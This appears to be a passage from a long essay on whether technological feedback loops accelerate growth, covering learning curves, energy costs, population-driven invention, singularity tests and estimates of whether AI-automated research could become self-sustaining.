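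Newer systems use language models as agents that write the circuit description and run the design software. *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025) describes two simple processors that an agent designed with help from engineers, especially in debugging. The agent used about a million tokens (pieces of text) for each processor. By 2026 engineers had a smaller role. *CHIA* (2026), a framework for this kind of research, cites work by the Verkor Team in which an agent designed a 1.5-gigahertz processor that can run Linux, and another project in which an agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. Leading commercial processors run several times faster, but no AI system could have done this work a few years ago.

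Agents are less reliable at drawing circuits transistor by transistor. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) gave agents 165 such tasks and scored their layouts on electrical performance and area if they passed physical and functional checks. Depending on the agent, average scores ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100 on the public tasks and from 1 to 67 on the private ones.

The companies that sell chip design software have moved quickly to offer AI agents. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all have them, and that the agents still depend on the companies' older tools. Downing also reports Cadence's claim that its Maestro models produce results up to 30% better than a general-purpose model's. That figure is the seller's best case, and it compares one AI model with another rather than with a team of engineers.

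Design is also only part of the time it takes to make a better chip. If a new chip takes two years, and half of that is design work that AI could do ten times as fast, the project would still take more than 13 months. The other year goes to steps such as testing and the three months in the factory. A denser chip also needs a new manufacturing process, which takes years of experiments on real silicon.

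## Does making more of something keep making it cheaper?

The cost of a product often falls as its makers gain experience, even if nobody invents a better version. Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, proposed a formula for this in 1936. He was describing the average labour cost of all the aeroplanes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Economists now usually apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit:

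c = c₁x^(−b)

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is total output to date, and b measures how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. This pattern is called a learning curve. At that rate, if the hundredth plane takes 10,000 hours of labour, the 200th takes 8,000 and the 400th takes 6,400. Each 20% saving requires twice as many planes as the last, so a factory with steady output improves more and more slowly.

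Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright thought costs fell partly because workers got faster with practice, but also because longer production runs spread machine setup time over more planes and better tooling let less skilled workers do the job.

### When the loop speeds up

Lower costs can lead to lower prices, which increase sales and so give makers more experience. Let η (eta) be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which yearly sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If makers pass on all their savings, then:

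dx/dt = kx^(bη)

where k is a constant. This is the equation for invention with bη in place of φ, and bη is the loop strength. Growth speeds up only if bη is above one. With b at 0.32, η must exceed about 3.1, so a 10% price cut would have to raise sales by almost 40%.

Suppose instead that η is 1.5, so bη is 0.48. Each doubling of total output then takes about 43% longer than the last. The loop can still amplify growth from another cause. If rising incomes increase demand by 5% a year, output will eventually grow by 5% ÷ (1 − 0.48), or 9.6% a year, and costs will fall by about 3% a year.

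The threshold varies widely between products. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) estimated b for 51 products and technologies. The table shows some of their estimates, with the elasticity of demand that each product or technology would need for growth to speed up.

| Product | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost or price | Saving per doubling of total output | Elasticity needed |
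|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Computer memory chips | 37 | 36% | 38% | 1.5 |
| PVC plastic | 22 | 6% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 11% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Aluminium | 39 | 2% | 13% | 4.9 |
| Wind turbines | 19 | 4% | 5% | 14 |

Dividing the growth of output by the fall in price gives an unreliable estimate of η. For solar panels the result is 2.6, exactly the threshold, but only because bη always equals one when output and price change at steady rates and we attribute all the growth in output to lower prices and all the fall in price to greater output. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere also increased sales of solar panels, and publicly funded research also made them cheaper, so the true loop strength was probably below one.

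A product can pass the threshold for a while. When solar power becomes slightly cheaper than coal power, a small further price cut can win many new customers, but the same cut wins few once most customers have switched.

### How long cost declines last

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's formula on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. The paper fitted the formula to data from before a given date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. It did the same with several rival formulas, including a general version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, however much people produce.

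Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, but Moore's was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because total output usually grew at a fairly steady rate. If total output grows by 10% a year and costs fall by 3% a year, we can relate the fall equally well to time or to total output. The accuracy of Wright's formula is therefore little evidence that production causes costs to fall.

The forecast errors were large. Using solar data up to 2009 and the Moore's law formula, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

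Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they made more than 6,000 cost forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The trends were persistent enough to be useful for forecasting, and the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as fast as their model predicted. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

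These samples overstate how common long declines are. Much of the data came from published learning curves, and researchers are more likely to draw a curve for a product that got cheaper. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book and cover less than 20 years. The studies are better evidence that an established decline often continues for another decade than that a new technology will get cheaper.

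Most technologies probably don't keep getting cheaper as we make more of them. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only offset the added difficulty of working less accessible deposits. The same may have happened in England's coal mines in the eighteenth century.

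### Solar panels, batteries and nuclear power

Solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013, both in 2013 money. Farmer and Lafond expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, to roughly 25 cents by 2025. By then, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money. That was still within the forecast's 95% range, which at twelve years ahead was about a factor of five either way.

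Models used to guide climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of complete solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Many of the models assumed a minimum price for solar power, and the actual price later fell below it.

Battery prices have fallen in a similar way. In industry surveys, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack was about $108 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, roughly 90% less than in 2010.

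The prices of solar panels and battery packs have fallen, but not steadily. A shortage of purified silicon raised panel prices in the mid-2000s, and expensive lithium raised battery pack prices in 2022. Prices can also fall faster than production costs. In 2024 and 2025, China had far more panel factories than it needed and most of the largest manufacturers lost money, so part of the latest price drop may not last.

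Falling panel prices also lower the cost of a solar farm less than they used to, because the frames, wiring, labour and grid connection have not become cheaper as quickly. If panels make up a quarter of the farm's cost, a 20% cut in their price makes the farm only 5% cheaper.

Nuclear power spread in the 1970s about as quickly as solar power did later, but its costs rose. Farmer and Lafond report that electricity from new American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive, and that official and expert forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In France, the later reactors in the building programme of the 1970s to 1990s cost more than the earlier ones, and the Flamanville reactor, which started up in 2024 after 17 years of work, cost about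 four times its original budget. South Korea, where companies built the same few designs repeatedly, reported falling costs.

The difference between solar panels and nuclear reactors probably has a lot to do with how often manufacturers can try again. A solar factory makes millions of nearly identical panels a year, so its engineers can test a small change and see the result within weeks. A reactor takes many years to build on its own site, often to a design that has changed since the last one. A change to one part of the plant can also force changes to many others. But some of the extra money spent on reactors made them safer, and on a learning curve that spending appears as a failure to improve.

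### Solar power for making solar panels

Solar power has a second loop, because factories can use electricity from panels to make more panels. How much this helps depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. Estimates for panels made in the mid-1970s were about ten years or more. By around 2000 it was roughly three years in a sunny place, and it is now about one year. A panel lasts 25 to 30 years, so today's panels generate many times the energy used to make them.

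If the stock of panels grows by a fraction g each year and a panel takes T years to generate the energy used to make it, making new panels uses a share gT of the energy that existing ones generate. With growth of 40% a year and a T of three years, gT is 1.2, so the industry uses more energy than all its panels supply and has to draw on other sources. With growth of 30% and a T of one year, the share is 0.3.

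Solar power can now supply the energy for its own expansion, which it could not do when it was growing fastest. That removes a limit on growth but does little to make panels cheaper. Suppose electricity is 10% of the cost of a panel, and panels are a quarter of the cost of solar electricity. Even if factories used only solar power, the loop strength would be 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. In practice it is lower, because most panels come from China, which gets more than half its electricity from coal.

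### Does experience cause the savings?

A learning curve can appear even if nobody learns anything from production. Suppose university research makes a product 3% cheaper every year, however much its makers produce. Demand grows by 5% a year as people get richer, and η is 1.5, so the falling price adds another 4.5%. Output then grows by 9.5% a year. Anyone who plots cost against total output will find a b of 3 ÷ 9.5, or about 0.32, and conclude that each doubling of output cuts costs by 20%, even though doubling output would not cut costs at all.

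Nordhaus made this criticism of learning curves in a 2014 article. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model, in which the slope of the observed curve is:

β = (a + bd) ÷ (d + aη)

Here a is the yearly fall in cost from causes other than production, d is the yearly growth in demand from causes other than price, and b is the true effect of experience. The observed slope β equals b only if a is zero. If b were 0.1 and the other figures above were unchanged, experience would reduce costs by 7% per doubling, but the curve would appear to show 23%.

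Milk is an extreme case among the 51 products and technologies. American dairy output grew by less than 1% a year, while a measure of productivity improved by 2% a year. If experience explained all of that improvement, each doubling of output would have to cut costs by 83%, which is absurd. Better breeding and feed are more likely causes.

Statisticians can't easily separate the effect of experience from that of other progress while output grows steadily, since both increase together. The Second World War broke this pattern. The American armed forces ordered what they needed in battle, with little regard to price, and their orders rose enormously and then fell. Ford was making 400 of its M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943, but far fewer by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling, which suggests that total output mattered more than the current rate of production.

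Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of wartime data and estimated how much of the fall in costs came from experience and how much from a steady trend over time. The last column gives the elasticity of demand at which a loop with the estimated b would speed up.

| Data | Saving per doubling of total output | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
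| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle (152 series) | 14% | 33% | 4.6 |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% | 18 |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% | 9.4 |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as did its earlier version, that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. This answers the most extreme form of Nordhaus's criticism, because the results are hard to explain if production had no effect on costs. But it also makes self-sustaining acceleration through sales less likely, because once the estimates allow for outside progress, such acceleration requires a much higher elasticity of demand than Wright's 20% would suggest.

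The evidence is strongest for labour. The estimate for contract prices is imprecise, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch is allowed its own time trend. Even the labour figures may overstate the effect of experience, because factories also installed more machinery. An earlier study by Thompson found that extra equipment explained most of the improvement in building Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during the war. Another study, of the Boeing plant that built B-17 bombers, found that, unlike at Ford, productivity stopped rising when the plant cut production.

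The wartime data also can't separate the effect of workers' practice from that of research that companies did because they had more orders. A government that subsidises solar panels to make them cheaper may not care which one cuts the cost. But if most of the savings come from research, each further doubling of sales may cut costs by less, because research tends to get harder.

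## Has economic growth as a whole kept speeding up?

Most technologies improve quickly for a while and then slow down, but an economy can keep moving on to new ones. The oldest explanation of why growth as a whole might speed up is a feedback loop between technology and population. Better farming feeds more people, and more people have more ideas, including ideas for improving farming.

### More people, more ideas

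Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) models this loop using two assumptions. The first is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. The second is that population grows until it uses up any increase in the food supply, as the economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, so better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones.

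Good evidence supports the second assumption. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500. Countries with better technology or more productive land had denser populations, but not clearly higher incomes.

In theory the loop is very strong. Kremer considers a third a generous estimate of land's share of income. At that share, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59% (2^⅔ = 1.59), because each person has less land to work. To feed twice as many people equally well, technology has to improve by 26% (2 ÷ 1.59 = 1.26). Similarly, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, who have about 3% more ideas.

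That is a loop strength of 3, compared with at most 0.06 for coal and pumping engines. Cunningham and colleagues add φ to the loop strength, and the total is above one whenever φ is above −2. Population growth could therefore have sped up progress even if each discovery made the next one harder.

In Kremer's simplest version, φ is 1 and the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If a population takes 1,000 years to grow from 100 million to 200 million, it reaches 400 million after another 500 years and 800 million after another 250. If the doublings continue forever, these periods add up to 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

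Kremer tested this prediction on population estimates that go back a million years. The table shows some of them, each with the average growth rate until the next estimate in the series.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% |
| 500 BC | 100 | 0.14% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
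| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Across the whole series, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. Three other sets of estimates put the increase between 0.50 and 0.82 points.

### Regions that lost contact

Population and technology could have risen together for some other reason, so Kremer also looked for societies that had developed separately. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been further ahead by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage began to end their isolation.

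| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |

The regions' technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the five places would fall into this order by chance one time in 120.

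That calculation rules out luck but not other advantages of a large landmass. Jared Diamond later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Europe and Asia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate.

The model also fits the sizes of the gaps poorly. To explain how crowded Europe, Asia and Africa had become by 1500, Kremer had to assume that population growth was about six times as sensitive to population size as the long-run data implied. Even then, the model predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure. The comparison is decent evidence that isolation and small populations held technology back, but it does not establish the exact formula.

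### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead divides history into long periods of steady growth, separated by jumps to a faster rate. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. This model fits the data with an average error of under 2%, while the best smoothly accelerating curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

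A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better, and Hanson had to add an extra phase, with a doubling time of 58 years, to get his model from farming to industry. He preferred a version that blends farming and industrial growth. That version predicted that industrial growth would keep rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or about 12% a year, but the world economy took about 19 years to double after 2000. Hanson also suggested that another jump in the growth rate within a century could cut the doubling time to weeks, although he based this on only two or three earlier jumps.

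*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) returned to the smooth curve but added randomness. In its model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but shocks such as plagues can set it back for a long time. The data run from 10,000 BC, when about 4 million people each produced $400 a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion.

Roodman ran the model 10,000 times from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories, so the model describes the long run well. But when he started it from 2019, output typically became infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years.

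He then fitted the model only to data up to a given date and checked its forecast for the next date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break from the earlier trend, and recent growth has been slower than the trend implies.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, simulated output soared and then collapsed.

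### How good are the early figures?

These three studies are less independent than they look. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economist Brad De Long built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's estimates. Angus Maddison's series also draws heavily on the atlas for the years before 1500.

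For his 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel checked the original sources. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration.

An error of a factor of 1.5 in one of these figures can turn an acceleration into a slowdown. By Kremer's estimates, population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.06% a year between then and 1500. If 255 million people were alive in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the first rate would be 0.042% and the second 0.034%.

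Kremer had argued that random errors would hide the relationship between population and growth rather than create it. He also noted that McEvedy and Jones thought population rose in bursts after major inventions, so they were unlikely to have built a smooth acceleration into their figures. These are fair arguments against bias, but they don't make the figures for any one period more accurate.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. He still thought smooth acceleration was more likely than a single jump, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because growth after 1500, when the data are better, rose more gradually than a single jump should have caused.

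The early data can't settle this argument. Both sides accept that growth rose enormously around the Industrial Revolution, and *A note on historical economic growth* also treats this as undisputed. The population loop may not explain all of that rise. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) built the loop into a model of the last several thousand years and found that the most important change was that inventors began to receive a larger share of their ideas' value.

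### Richer people had fewer children

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. It predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was more than five years either way. But *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a historian who says the curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993.

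When the day arrived, about 8.3 billion people were alive, and the population was growing by a little over 0.8% a year. Kremer's figure of 0.52 percentage points per billion people would imply growth of more than 4% a year. The actual rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968.

Kremer's fuller model allows for this change. People can only have children so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, incomes start to rise. At first, higher incomes help more children survive. Later they lead to smaller families, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable, especially for women with better-paid work, and partly because people stay in education longer.

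Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have slightly more than two today. China's population has been shrinking since 2022. In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

This change broke the strongest part of the loop. A 1% improvement in technology once supported 3% more people, but in rich countries it now adds no people, or may even reduce births. The population loop therefore contributes nothing to the total, which leaves only φ and any weaker loops. When Kremer tried to fit both ancient and modern growth, he estimated φ at 0.4, well below the threshold of one.

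Growth has continued because a larger share of people became researchers and more countries joined in the research. Neither change can go on forever. Under the formula g = λn ÷ (1 − φ), growth eventually stops if research effort stops growing. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model that also includes saving and research budgets. In that model, spending a larger share of income on research makes people permanently richer, but the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth.

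### Steady growth, or slower

In the countries with the most advanced technology, output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Growth of income per person had earlier risen from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century. These countries are the best place to look for further acceleration because poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting existing methods.

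Since the mid-twentieth century, growth has mostly slowed. American output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1973, 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, and 2% between 2019 and 2025. In Britain and the euro area it has grown by less than 1% a year since 2007. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that most industrialised countries have had a similar slowdown.

The world economy grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. Without China's rapid catch-up, world growth in recent decades would have been even lower.

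### Were the great inventions one-off gains?

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century after 1870 was special because its main improvements, such as bringing running water and electric light into homes, could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet by 1958 and has hardly become faster since. By Gordon's estimates, American total factor productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, but 0.6% a year between 1970 and 1994. Computers and the internet raised the growth rate to 1.0% for a decade, and then it fell to 0.4%.

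Mokyr replies that scientists now have tools, such as gene sequencing and fast computers, that are far better than those inventors had in 1900, and that people have never been good at imagining the next great invention. Others expect a delay like the one David described for electric motors, in which the costs of reorganising come before most of the benefit.

Some economists have also suggested that the statistics miss the value of free services such as online search. This omission probably explains only a small part of the slowdown. The economist Chad Syverson estimated that if American productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, annual output a decade later would have been nearly $3 trillion higher, which is much more than plausible estimates of what the statistics miss.

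Gordon is more convincing about the past than about the future. Each invention can raise productivity only so much, so growth depends on how often new ones arrive and how much they matter. His figures show that inventions after 1970 added less to measured productivity than earlier ones did, but not that this will continue. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention. Gordon's book also came out before the current generation of AI.

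### Why one fast sector need not carry the rest

Computing improved enormously during the same decades that productivity growth slowed. Both can happen at once because most work involves several necessary tasks, and a computer may speed up only some of them.

Suppose a tailor spends half an hour cutting each shirt and half an hour sewing it, and so makes one shirt an hour. With a machine that cuts ten times as fast, each shirt takes 33 minutes, and the tailor makes about 1.8 an hour. With a machine that cuts instantly, each shirt still takes 30 minutes, and the tailor makes two an hour. No further improvement in cutting can raise output, because sewing is now the bottleneck.

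The economist William Baumol described a similar effect across whole economies in 1967. An industry that improves quickly needs fewer workers and its products become cheap, so it often becomes a smaller part of the economy. Services that are harder to improve, such as teaching and nursing, become a larger part and pull average growth down towards their slower rate. In the United States, about 40% of workers farmed in 1900, compared with less than 2% today. Farming now produces about 1% of the country's GDP, so halving its costs would free only about half a per cent of the economy's resources.

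Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply Baumol's argument to automation and argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, machines keep taking over new tasks, which raises their owners' share of income. But the tasks machines already do keep getting cheaper, which lowers that share. These two effects can cancel out, so growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything. This could explain why two centuries of automation, from steam engines to chips, have not made growth accelerate continuously. The same argument applies to research if some of its steps still need people.

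Charles Jones, one of the three, calls such tasks "weak links". In recent work with Christopher Tonetti on American industries, he finds that much of past productivity growth came from moving tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster. The tasks that people still do limit overall growth.

This assumes people can't easily do without the slow-improving tasks. If customers were just as happy with a shirt that needed no sewing, the tailor could stop sewing and the bottleneck would disappear.

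### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested whether fast-improving information technology is replacing everything else. He defines a singularity as a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this can happen depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far people switch from one thing to another when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above one, spending shifts towards whatever is getting cheaper, and the fast-improving sector makes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below one, spending shifts towards the slow-improving sectors, which then hold back overall growth (Baumol's effect).

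He first looked at what Americans buy, using up to 90 categories of spending between 1929 and 2013. Overall, people spent a smaller share of their money on things that became relatively cheaper, as Baumol would expect. After 1990 the opposite seemed to happen, but the effect was too weak to be sure. In a group of industries with reliable data, these shifts slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year, and nearly all of the slowdown came from petrol.

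Nordhaus then considered whether businesses can replace workers with computers and software. He simulated an economy in which this kind of capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth stayed fairly ordinary for about 70 years and then rose sharply. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence against a singularity later this century, so Nordhaus also looked for earlier signs in American data.

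His model predicts six things:

- Productivity growth should rise.
- Capital should receive a growing share of national income.
- Capital goods should get cheaper at an increasing rate.
- The amount of capital should grow rapidly compared with output.
- Computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital.
- Wages should grow faster and faster.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, reports that four of the six failed. For example, productivity growth drifted slightly downwards between 1949 and 2014, and capital goods were not getting cheaper any faster than before.

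The two predictions that held were that capital's share of income would rise and that computers and software would make up a growing share of all capital. Capital's share of income had grown by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share reaches 80%, which at this pace would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus warns that economists don't fully understand why the share has risen. Much of the rise may come from housing and measurement problems, which are unrelated to computers.

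Nordhaus published a revised version in 2021, before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for AI. Capital's share of income has risen further since then, and in late 2025 workers in American businesses received the smallest share since records began in 1947. Productivity has also grown somewhat faster than in the 2010s, but no faster than during the computer boom of the late 1990s, which faded within a decade.

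*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a newer model in which a singularity is possible under different conditions. Output can become infinite in finite time even if each extra piece of data helps less than the last, because data do not wear out and the economy keeps building more machines to use them. The model does not establish how easily machines can replace the slow-improving parts of a real economy.

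## What does this history suggest about AI that improves AI?

In all the loops so far, people did the inventing. Steam engines drained mines and computers checked circuits, but engineers decided what to try next. A country needs decades to raise and train more engineers. If AI can do the inventing, a company can add inventors by buying more chips, or by writing software that gets more work out of the chips it has. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

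The argument that AI will continue the historical pattern is that technologies have always helped people build their successors. Engineers used chips to design better chips for decades, but still came to need 18 times the research effort to keep improving them at the same pace. AI research also depends on computing power, experiments and people, which may not improve as fast as the AI does.

### Copying the inventor

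The strongest loop in the historical record is the one Kremer described, in which more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people. It ended when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI could bring back a version of it, because a company can run more AI researchers whenever its software becomes more efficient.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual algebra. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and let A be the efficiency of that software. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort R rises in proportion to A. If the number of chips stays the same, the equation dA/dt = R^λ A^φ becomes:

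dA/dt = cA^(λ+φ)

Growth now speeds up if λ + φ is above one. If λ is 0.75 and φ is 0.5, the exponent on A is 0.5 with a fixed team of human researchers, so growth slows, but 1.25 with AI researchers, so growth accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

The historical estimates of φ range from about 0.8 for chips to −2.4 for the American economy, so we can't use them to determine which case applies to AI. Diminishing returns to research are common enough that we should expect them in AI too, but estimating their size requires data on AI.

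The relevant measure is how fast AI software has improved relative to the effort put into it. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so efficiency triples. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore about one, compared with more than five for chips. That puts fully automated software research almost exactly on the threshold, so small errors in the data could change the answer.

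Davidson and colleagues get a more dramatic result by adding feedback loops through other technologies and through research budgets. In their simulation, where AI does all software research and other sectors are 5% automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, the six years are not a forecast from today. Ord does not think anyone in the field expects infinite growth. Such a model can still be useful if it describes a long stretch of progress before some limit takes hold.

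### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the loop while people and AI share the work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests into one score. A model gains roughly one point when its training becomes 15% more efficient. They estimate that research effort must rise as fast as efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The loop can therefore sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

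Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. The company would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

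That is below 15%, but both numbers are uncertain. The table repeats the calculation with smaller productivity gains and with another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. The last two columns show the strength of the loop, scaled so that the threshold is 1.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if it grows tenfold each year |
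|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Twofold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous pair of figures passes the test for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only what people get done, and research depends on other inputs too. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest points were probably worth more than the earlier ones, so the researchers don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

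Naam, who had used Intel as an example of a company that improves itself without runaway progress, is more sceptical. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the table's third column, a gap that wide corresponds to a productivity gain of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how much faster AI makes researchers.

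### How much faster do researchers work?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers' own estimates. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, the median worker thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. The median estimate of the value multiplier was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

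Anthropic's fourfold figure is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it measures quantity rather than quality. In the second quarter of 2026, each of Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that, for this reason, the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the figure implies for research as a whole, of which coding is only a part. All of Kwa's models gave a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with that conclusion.

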